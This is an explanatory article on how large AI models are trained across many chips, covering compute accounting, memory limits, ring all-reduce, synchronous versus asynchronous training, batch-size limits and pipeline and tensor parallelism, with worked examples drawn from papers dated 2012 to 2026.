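# Scaling compute, parallel training and distributed data as drivers of AI progress, 2012 to 2026

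## Why one model is trained on many machines at once

A large AI model is a neural network, a long chain of matrix multiplications whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network by running examples through it, measuring the error in its output, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating the process. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens (pieces averaging about three quarters of an English word), and the task is to predict the next token.

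Distributed training spreads this process over many processors. In 2012 researchers trained a landmark image-recognition network on two graphics chips. By 2026 the largest runs used more than 100,000 accelerators, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A fast network joins them into a cluster that works on one job. Developers use many chips because a single chip would take far too long and cannot hold the model. The drawback is that the chips must keep exchanging results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another.

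### One training step

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, text goes through the network layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The error, or loss, is high when the tokens that actually came next had low probabilities. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed. These values make up the gradient, which has one entry for each parameter. A chip's memory usually has room for only part of the batch (the text used for one update), so the chip processes the batch in pieces and adds up the gradients. Finally, a rule called the optimiser moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss.

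Large language models can train on millions of tokens per batch. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, used about 3.2 million, which Avesani and colleagues equate to about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 16 million tokens per batch for most of its configurations and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in total. At that batch size, training would take roughly a million updates.

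Those updates have to happen in order, because each gradient depends on the parameters the previous update produced. Extra machines can shorten a step, but they cannot work on step 500 while others are still on step 499 unless they use outdated parameters.

### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The training compute of a model is the total number of FLOP that went into training it, and a simple rule estimates it:

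C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, clearly derives the 6. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass does the same amount of work twice, which adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6. It calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs to continue the calculation, and how the loss depends on the layer's own parameters, which the optimiser needs.

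Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. For that run, the rule gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The approximation leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier tokens in its passage (the "attention" operation). By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this adds about 4% for a model of Llama 3's dimensions processing passages of 8,192 tokens, but about two thirds for passages of 131,072. Developers do most of their training on the shorter passages, so the approximation still holds. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the parameter count N must include only those in use.

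### Too slow and too large for one chip

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In the Llama 3 run, each Nvidia H100 chip sustained about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 40,000 years to complete a run of Grok 4's size. If 100,000 chips each sustained the same speed, they would need about 145 days.

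Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or a little over 100 days on 100,000 chips, which is close to the first estimate. That implies a faster rate per chip than Meta achieved, but the difference is not surprising, because both estimates rely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

Developers have needed more chips even as chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable of their date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. Developers have made up the difference by spending more, running more chips in parallel and training for longer.

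Memory is the harder limit, since patience does not help. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what a chip has to store for each parameter when it trains with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The optimiser, though, needs 32-bit numbers, because its changes are so small that 16-bit rounding would swallow many of them. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, applies the count to a model of 70 billion parameters:

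| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model would fill 14 of them before processing any tokens. The largest model that one H100 could train this way has 5 billion parameters.

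In practice the ceiling is lower still, because the chip must also keep the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass uses them. For GPT-2, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB when training on 32 passages of roughly a thousand tokens each, compared with 24 GB for everything in the table. Discarding most activations and recalculating them when needed reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

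### Dividing the work

In data parallelism, each worker (a chip or a group of chips) holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and all make the same update.

Model parallelism splits the model itself across chips, so that each chip stores and computes only part of it. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, while pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different chips. Large runs combine both with data parallelism, using methods that developers worked out mainly between 2018 and 2021.

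Data parallelism shortens training, and model parallelism makes it possible to train a model too large for one machine's memory. Both need a rule for what happens when one worker finishes before another. In synchronous training, all workers wait for one another at every update, so their copies of the model stay identical. In asynchronous training, each worker sends its gradient and continues immediately, using parameters that may be several updates old.

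If every worker in synchronous training starts from the same parameters and processes an equal share of the batch, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of the whole batch. Mehta proves that training then goes through the same sequence of parameters as it would on one enormous chip, apart from rounding. Asynchronous training lacks this guarantee because an outdated copy of the model produces a different gradient from the same text.

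### Adding up the gradients

Synchronous data parallelism needs an operation called all-reduce, in which every worker starts with its own gradient and ends with the sum of all the gradients. In the obvious method, each worker sends its whole gradient to every other worker. With 1,000 workers and a gradient of 140 GB (70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each), each worker would send about 140 terabytes per step. That would take about 47 minutes over a link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed in Meta's Llama 3 clusters.

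Ring all-reduce does the same job in seconds. The workers form a ring, and each sends data only to the next one. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr, 2026) illustrates it with four workers. Each worker cuts its gradient into four chunks, a, b, c and d. First, worker 1 sends its chunk a to worker 2, worker 2 sends its b to worker 3, worker 3 sends its c to worker 4, and worker 4 sends its d to worker 1. Each worker adds the chunk it receives to its own chunk of the same letter, then passes that partial sum on. The table shows the sums, where a1 is worker 1's version of chunk a.

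| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | d4+d1 | a1+a2 | b2+b3 | c3+c4 |
| After step 2 | c3+c4+c1 | d4+d1+d2 | a1+a2+a3 | b2+b3+b4 |
| After step 3 | all of b | all of c | all of d | all of a |

After three steps, each worker has the finished total for one chunk. Over three more steps, the workers pass these totals around the ring, replacing their old chunks with them, until every worker has all four.

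With N workers (N now counts workers, not parameters) there are 2(N−1) steps, and in each step a worker sends 1/N of the gradient, so each worker sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient in total. That is 1.5 times for four workers and 1.998 times for a thousand, and it stays below 2 for any number of workers. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan showing that in any all-reduce at least one worker must send this much.

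A worker therefore sends nearly 280 GB to exchange the 140 GB gradient. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes about 6 seconds. This estimate assumes one link per worker, which is pessimistic because each copy of a model this size needs a group of chips. If 16 chips share a copy and each has its own link, each chip handles a sixteenth of the gradient and the exchange takes about 0.35 seconds.

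Whether 0.35 seconds matters depends on how long the arithmetic takes. Training this model on a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP. At the Llama 3 speed, 1,024 chips finish that in 16 seconds, and the exchange adds 2%. On 16,384 chips the arithmetic takes 1 second but the exchange still takes 0.35, so communication takes up a quarter of the step. Developers hide some of this time by sending the gradients of the last layers, which are ready first, while the chips are still computing the gradients of the earlier ones.

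A ring also needs more steps as workers are added, and each step has a fixed starting delay. For small messages, that delay takes longer than moving the data, so software may switch to a tree, in which partial sums flow up to one worker and the total flows back down. The formulas of Avesani and colleagues give 2,046 steps for 1,024 workers in a ring and about 20 in a balanced tree. The ring remains the usual choice for large gradients because it keeps all the links evenly busy.

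### Why waiting grows with the cluster

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic, and it is never close to 100%. Meta measured 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, and doubling the chips multiplied the total speed by about 1.86. Utilisation covers only the time a run is working, so it excludes the time lost when failures stop large runs outright.

Irregular timing accounts for some of the loss. In a ring, a worker cannot take its next step until it receives data from the worker before it, so one worker's delay can spread to the others. Fazel and colleagues modelled identical workers with random, exponentially distributed delays and found that each worker's idle time approaches 50% of the exchange as the ring grows. This is a mathematical result that assumes very irregular machines. Perfectly regular machines need not wait at all, and a well-run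 cluster should fall somewhere in between.

Amdahl's law describes the general problem. If a share s of a job cannot be divided among machines, N machines speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

*Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (2026) reports that going from one GPU to eight raised training speed from 4,442 to 26,618 examples per second, a factor of 5.99. This corresponds to an s of about 4.9%. With that s, 100 GPUs would train 17 times as fast as one, and no number of GPUs could train more than about 20 times as fast. At 1,000 GPUs, each GPU would spend 98% of its time waiting.

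Large language models scale much better, because each training step contains much more arithmetic to divide. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss language model, kept about 80% efficiency when training went from 32 GPUs to 4,096. If 32 GPUs is the baseline, only about 0.2% of the work could not be divided. The team achieved this by combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones and overlapping communication with computation. They still describe communication, more than chip speed, as the limit at large scale.

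The other remedy is a larger batch, which gives every chip more to do between exchanges. Beyond a certain size, however, extra examples barely improve the gradient. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best batch size for the largest models they could train was 1 to 2 million tokens by the end of training. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept its batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model processed 16 passages per update instead of 32. Meta attributes the fall in utilisation from 43% to 41% to that change.

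## 2012 to 2018: From asynchronous servers to synchronised GPUs

In 2012 Google trained unusually large neural networks on thousands of ordinary processor cores in its data centres, letting the machines work without waiting for one another. The same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained an unusually large network on two graphics cards (GPUs). By 2018 large runs commonly combined Google's use of many machines with Toronto's use of GPUs, but made all of them wait for one another at every update. Training this way needs large batches, and from 2016 researchers tried to find out how large a batch can be before further increases stop helping.

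### DistBelief and its parameter server

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, Google's distributed training system. It used CPUs because GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 GB of memory and gave little speed-up for models that did not fit. DistBelief could divide one model among several machines, but the speed-up depended on the model. A speech-recognition network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down, because each had less to compute and more data to exchange. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one.

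To use thousands of cores, Google added data parallelism. The copies of the model communicated only through a parameter server, a group of machines that stored the current parameters between them. Each copy repeated the same cycle:

1. It fetched the current parameters from the server.
2. It computed a gradient on a small batch of examples.
3. It sent the gradient to the server, which updated the parameters straight away.

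Google named the method Downpour SGD, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, or training on small random batches. The method suited a shared data centre, where machines differ in speed and sometimes fail. One failed machine stalls a whole synchronous run, but in DistBelief the other copies kept training.

The large cluster trained the speech network to a given accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a single GPU needed, though this comparison ignored the cluster's higher cost. The 1.7-billion-parameter network sorted pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into 21,000 categories with just over 15% accuracy, a relative improvement of more than 60% on the previous best.

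Dean and colleagues admitted that theory gave little assurance that such loose coordination would work. They kept it stable by starting each run with a single copy of the model and adding the others later. They also used Adagrad, a rule that gives each parameter its own learning rate (the number that scales its updates). Adagrad sets this rate by dividing a constant by the square root of the sum of the parameter's past squared gradients, so parameters with large past gradients get lower rates.

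### How a gradient becomes outdated

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and a loss of w²/2, so the gradient is w and the best value of w is 0. Each update subtracts the learning rate, here 0.5, times the gradient. If w starts at 10 and four workers fetch it at the same moment, all four compute a gradient of 10. The first worker's update moves w to 5, where the correct gradient is 5. When the second worker's gradient arrives, the server still subtracts 0.5 × 10.

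| Update | One worker: gradient | One worker: new w | Four workers: gradient | Four workers: new w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 10 | −5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 10 | −10 |

The single worker approaches 0, while the four workers overshoot it and end at −10, as far from the best value as they started. With a learning rate of 0.1, the four workers no longer overshoot. Their outdated gradients take w to 6, close to the 6.56 that a single worker reaches after four updates. Outdated gradients do harm when the updates applied since they were computed are large enough to change the gradient substantially.

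Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) measured this delay in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, an extended version of a 2016 workshop paper from Google. They trained an 18-layer image network asynchronously on 40 machines and counted how many updates occurred between a worker fetching a parameter and the server applying that worker's gradient for it. The average was 14.5 updates in the top layer and 39.0 in the bottom layer. The delay is longer in the bottom layer because a worker needs that layer's parameters first, at the start of the forward pass, and finishes their gradient last, at the end of the backward pass. In that time, each of the other 39 machines typically sends one update.

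To test the effect of the delay, the team trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and deliberately gave it old gradients. The error on unseen digits was 0.36% with fresh gradients, 0.47% with an average delay of 20 updates and 0.79% with 50. These figures understate the harm, because training became unstable above a delay of about 15, and the team had to introduce the delay gradually, lower the learning rate and sometimes start again.

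### Two graphics cards, then three servers

The Toronto network, AlexNet, avoided the problem because its two cards worked on the same batch in step. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Its 60 million parameters were too many to train on one GTX 580 card with 3 GB of memory, so they put half of each layer on each card. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers. For example, the third layer took input from the whole of the second, while each half of the fourth used only the third-layer results already on its own card. The team could choose where to connect the halves so that communication stayed an acceptable fraction of the arithmetic.

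Training took five to six days. In the 2012 ImageNet competition a variant of the network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was missing from the model's five best guesses, so the figure is not comparable with DistBelief's accuracy on 21,000 categories.)

Hardware accounts for only part of that margin. The two-card network's error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many units in most of its image-filtering layers. The team also used a simpler formula for each unit's output, which made a network learn six times as fast in a smaller test. They nevertheless expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

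Google had used DistBelief on 1,000 machines, with 16,000 cores in total, to train a network on unlabelled YouTube images, and some of the network's units had learned to respond to faces or cats. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reproduced this kind of result at Stanford with three servers, each holding four GPUs, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing). The best unit in their 1.8-billion-parameter network told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, where guessing would have given 65%. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000.

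The network between the servers mattered as much as the GPUs. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending the gradient of a 250-million-parameter model over ordinary Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds, while a GPU needed only milliseconds per image to compute it. They therefore linked their servers with InfiniBand, a much faster connection used in supercomputers. They also divided each image into regions and gave each GPU the part of the model that handled one region, so the GPUs mainly had to exchange values near the borders.

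Coates and colleagues used 16 servers to train a network of 11.2 billion parameters in about three days. It did slightly worse than the smaller network, with its best units scoring 86.5% on faces instead of 88.2%, and 69.4% on cats instead of 73.0%. They suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Waiting, with a few spare workers

Waiting for the slowest worker wastes little time with two GPUs but can waste a lot with a hundred. When Chen and colleagues ran 100 workers synchronously, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of updates, but the last one arrived that quickly in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. Failing hardware or other jobs on the same machine can slow a worker, so the slowest worker is not always the same one.

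The remedy was to use more workers than each update needs. The server updates the parameters as soon as it has enough gradients and discards the late ones, so it never uses an outdated gradient.

Discarding gradients means that each update uses fewer examples, so training takes more updates. The image network needed 137,500 updates with 50 gradients per update and 76,200 with 100. Chen and colleagues combined these counts with the measured waiting times to estimate the total training time for each way of dividing 100 machines. The estimated time was shortest when each update waited for 96 machines and treated the other 4 as spares.

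They then compared this method with asynchronous training on the same image network. Synchronous training was about half a percentage point more accurate on unseen images. It took 3 hours longer with 53 workers, but 6 hours less with 106 and 18 hours less with 212. Larger clusters favoured synchronous training because adding workers makes the gradients in asynchronous training older, and the asynchronous runs needed more passes over the data to compensate. On a second task, generating small images, asynchronous training on 8 or 16 workers did worse than ordinary training on one.

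These results removed the main practical reason to accept outdated gradients within a single data centre. Asynchronous methods returned later in reinforcement learning and in training across distant sites, where machines would lose more time waiting for each other.

### The trouble with large batches

Adding workers to a synchronous run either enlarges the batch or leaves each worker with less to do. In 2016, enlarging the batch looked risky. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six small networks for image and speech recognition, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. Every run continued until the loss stopped improving. Both versions fitted their training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch versions were less accurate on unseen data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage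 points.

They attributed the difference to the shape of the loss around the final parameters. They argued that the noisy gradients from small batches push the parameters out of narrow valleys and into wide ones. In a wide valley, a small mismatch between the training data and new data changes the loss only slightly. To test this, they searched a tiny region around each final model for the highest loss. In one image network, their measure of how sharply the loss rose was about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training. The two kinds of solution therefore differed in sharpness, but the test did not show that sharpness caused the errors.

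*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggested instead that large batches do no harm if training includes enough updates and a suitable learning rate. However, its largest batch was only 4,096 examples.

### ImageNet in one hour

The demonstration that convinced many developers came from Facebook, where Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters, on the 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet competition. Training for 90 passes through the data took 29 hours on 8 GPUs with batches of 256 images, but one hour on 256 GPUs with batches of 8,192. Each GPU processed 32 images per update in both cases.

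The larger batch reduced the number of updates from about 450,000 to 14,000, so each update had to achieve more. Goyal and colleagues used a linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k whenever the batch grows k times. The reasoning starts from k ordinary updates with learning rate η, where g₁ to g_k are the gradients of k successive batches:

w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

Merging the k batches into one gives a single update with the average gradient and a new learning rate η′:

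w_new = w − η′(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)/k

If the gradients were the same in both cases, the two results would agree when η′ = kη. The gradients differ slightly because each one in the first case uses the parameters left by the previous update, while those in the second all use the starting parameters.

In the one-parameter example, when four batches are merged, the rule raises a learning rate of 0.5 to 2, and a single update takes w from 10 to −10, where the four outdated gradients also left it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule gives 0.4, and the update takes w safely to 6. Oversized batches and outdated gradients both fail because they replace a series of corrections, each calculated from the result of the last, with several calculated from one starting point.

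Gradients change fastest at the beginning of training, so Goyal and colleagues added a warm-up. Over the first five passes through the data they raised the learning rate in small steps from 0.1 to its full value of 3.2. Their tests show how much depended on these choices:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warm-up | Error on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | None | 41.67% |
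| 8,192 | 0.57 (scaled by the square root of 32) | Gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (scaled by 32) | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Held at 0.1 for five passes, then raised at once | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual | 23.74% |

The best large-batch result was within 0.14 points of the small-batch one, roughly the variation between repeated runs. The training loss also followed almost the same course after the warm-up. In runs without gradual warm-up, the training error was worse too. This suggests that large batches made the data harder to fit, which better settings could fix, rather than causing the inherent weakness on new data that Keskar and colleagues had described.

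Using 32 times as many GPUs made training 29 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of about 90%. The gradient was only about 100 MB, so the all-reduce exchange could run over 50-gigabit Ethernet while the GPUs were still computing the backward pass.

The method became less accurate at larger batch sizes. The error rose to 24.79% at a batch of 16,384, and training broke down altogether beyond 65,536. Using five times as many training images did not noticeably change the limit. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) used a modified optimiser and a different warm-up to train the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs with a batch of 32,000. The network reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with about 76.3% in the Facebook run.

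### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Batches of a few thousand images were near the limit for ImageNet, while OpenAI was using batches of over a million observations to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei attributed the difference to the noise in the gradient in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

The true gradient, G, is the average over all possible training examples. A batch gives only an estimate of it, because examples differ. The simplest form of their gradient noise scale is

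B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The numerator is the variance of each entry in the gradient, added up over all entries, and measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. The denominator, the signal, is the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B. If the noise scale is 10,000, the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal in a batch of 100, equal to it in a batch of 10,000, and 1% of it in a batch of a million. Doubling the batch size therefore makes each update much better at 100 examples but barely improves it at a million.

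The effect on learning follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the learning rate and H the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current parameters. The expected loss after one update is approximately

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The second term is the gain from moving downhill. The third is the loss from overshooting, which grows with the noise and shrinks as the batch grows. Choosing the ε that makes the whole expression smallest gives

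best learning rate = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

improvement in loss = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), and ε_max and ΔL_max are the values for a gradient without noise. If the loss curves equally in every direction, B_noise equals B_simple. When B is much smaller than B_noise, the best learning rate is nearly proportional to B, which is the linear scaling rule. As B approaches B_noise the best learning rate levels off, and continuing to scale it in proportion makes training diverge.

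Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates needed with an enormous batch, and E_min the number of examples needed with a tiny one. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and it should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over the run. The formula gives these costs:

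| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

The number of updates determines how long the run takes if there are always enough chips, and the number of examples determines how much computation it uses. At a tenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch nearly halves the time and uses about 9% more computation. At ten times the critical size, doubling the batch saves less than 5% of the time and nearly doubles the computation.

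McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on tasks in image recognition, image generation, language and games. Critical batch sizes ranged from 20 images, for a network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations for the full version of Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound, because it was impractical to repeat that run at many batch sizes. The noise scale usually predicted the critical size to within about a factor of ten. This estimate is rough but useful, because critical sizes differed by a factor of 500,000 across tasks and a developer can measure the noise during an ordinary run.

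They also found that the critical batch size typically grows tenfold or more during training. As the model improves, the true gradient shrinks while the differences between individual examples' gradients remain, so the noise scale rises. A developer can therefore save computation by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Larger models had larger noise scales because they reached a lower loss, and size made little difference when models were compared at the same loss.

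### Testing the limit on 168,160 models

Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google checked the pattern without relying on a theory of noise. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), they trained 168,160 models on seven sets of images and text and counted the updates each needed to reach a fixed error on unseen data. Earlier studies had often tuned the learning rate for one batch size and adjusted it by a rule for the others, which favours the size that was tuned. Shallue and colleagues searched for the best settings separately at every batch size, usually with 100 attempts each.

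In every case, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates needed, then reduced it by less, and eventually did not reduce it at all. The batch size at which the gains began to shrink depended strongly on the model and the optimiser. ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than an older image network trained on the same photographs. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into each new one, also extended the gains to larger batches. The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size, but it did not reliably follow the linear rule or a square-root rule, so the Facebook recipe does not automatically carry over to other models.

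Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches inherently make models worse. They attributed much of the earlier disagreement to how researchers had limited training. Fixing the number of passes through the data favours small batches, which make more updates, while fixing the number of updates favours large batches, which process more data. They also noted that Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes.

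The earlier worry was partly right. Noise from small batches does seem to protect against overfitting in some cases, but other methods can have the same effect. ResNet-50 trained with batch sizes above 16,384 did not reach the target error within the training budget until the team added label smoothing, which discourages a model from becoming overconfident in its training labels.

### Language models and the ceiling on data parallelism

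Kaplan and colleagues estimated a critical batch size of 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest language models of 2020, but the estimate did not show what makes it grow. Larger models usually train on more text, so the effects of model size and data size are hard to tell apart. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted the two effects separately. They found that the critical batch size depended mainly on the amount of data. This agrees with the earlier finding that model size matters little at a given loss, since a model that trains on more text reaches a lower loss.

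It seems to conflict with Shallue and colleagues, who found no consistent effect of dataset size. They probably found none because they trained every model to a fixed error, so a larger dataset changed which examples the model saw but did not make it train to a lower loss.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted formula and uses it to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, keeping 20% below the limit for safety:

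B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

Here B* is the critical batch size in tokens and D the number of training tokens.

| Training tokens | Critical batch size | Updates at that batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.39 million | 2,600 |
| 152 billion | 4.1 million | 37,000 |
| 15.6 trillion (as for Llama 3) | 36 million | 430,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation to 100 times as much data as the row above, and to a model more than 300 times as large as any that Zhang and colleagues trained. The estimate is at least consistent with Meta's choice of 16 million tokens, which would be a little under half the limit.

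Because the exponent is below 1, the useful batch size grows more slowly than the dataset. Ten times as much text allows a batch about 3 times as large, so the run still needs about 3.4 times as many updates, one after another. If a developer makes both the model and the dataset ten times as large, training takes 100 times the computation, but the larger batch can occupy only about 3 times as many workers with the same number of tokens each. If the workers are no faster, the run takes about 34 times as long.

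Batch size also limits how many copies of the model can work at once. A batch of 36 million tokens contains about 4,400 passages of 8,192 tokens, so it can occupy at most about 4,400 copies unless the developer also splits individual passages across chips. Without such splitting, using 100,000 chips on that batch would require spreading each copy over more than 20 of them.

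## 2018 to 2021: Splitting a model too large for one chip

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on batches of 1,536 passages. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that data parallelism could have used at most 1,536 GPUs, one per passage, but OpenAI used roughly 10,000. None of those GPUs could hold a copy of the model on its own, because GPT-3's 175 billion parameters took up 2.8 TB during training, at 16 bytes each.

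Between 2018 and 2021, engineers at Google, Nvidia and Microsoft developed several ways to split a model across chips. The methods differ in what each chip stores, what it sends and how often, which determines how close together the chips have to be.

### Pipeline parallelism: different layers on different chips

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) split a network into stages of consecutive layers and put each stage on its own accelerator chip. Each chip stores only the parameters, gradients and optimiser values for its stage. It sends the output of its last layer to the next chip during the forward pass, and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to its input to the previous chip during the backward pass.

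If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one chip would work at a time. Huang and colleagues therefore cut each batch into micro-batches, so that a chip can start on the next micro-batch while later chips process the previous one. With three stages and four micro-batches, the forward pass looks like this (the numbers are micro-batches):

| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
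| Stage 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle | idle |
| Stage 2 | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle |
| Stage 3 | idle | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The backward pass follows the same pattern from the last stage to the first. With p stages and m micro-batches, each pass takes m + p − 1 slots and each chip works in m of them, so

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, the idle share is 7/39, or 18%. It would be 88% with one undivided batch and 5% with 128 micro-batches.

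The chips add up the gradients of all the micro-batches and update the parameters once, at the end of the batch. Every micro-batch therefore uses the same parameters, and the result matches training on one chip. Some other pipelines avoid the idle time by starting the next batch before the update, but they then compute with outdated parameters.

Huang and colleagues found that a translation model split into 8 stages, with 32 micro-batches, ran 6.3 times as fast as when only one chip worked at a time, close to the 6.6 that the formula predicts. They called the idle time negligible once there were four times as many micro-batches as stages, but eight chips doing the work of about six suggests otherwise. An image network with layers of unequal size gained much less from eight chips, because every stage has to wait for the slowest.

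The team also recalculated activations instead of storing them. Together, these methods fit 83.9 billion parameters on 128 TPU cores with 16 GB of memory each, 298 times as many as one core could hold without them. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter model to translate 102 languages into English, and it outperformed models trained separately for individual languages.

GPipe finishes all the forward passes before starting any backward pass, so each chip has to keep intermediate results in memory for all m micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues used a schedule in which each chip soon starts alternating between one forward and one backward pass, so it holds results for at most p micro-batches at once. They also gave each chip several separate groups of layers. In a 16-layer model on 4 chips, for example, the first chip might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. With two groups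 per chip, the pipeline fills and empties in half the time, and the idle share for 8 stages and 32 micro-batches falls from 18% to 10%, but the chips send data to one another twice as often.

Using more micro-batches also reduces the idle share, but it requires a larger batch or smaller micro-batches. The critical batch size limits how large the batch can usefully be, and small micro-batches can leave each chip with matrices too small to multiply efficiently.

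### Tensor parallelism: one layer on several chips

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, divided the layers themselves. Their method suits the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. Half of each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

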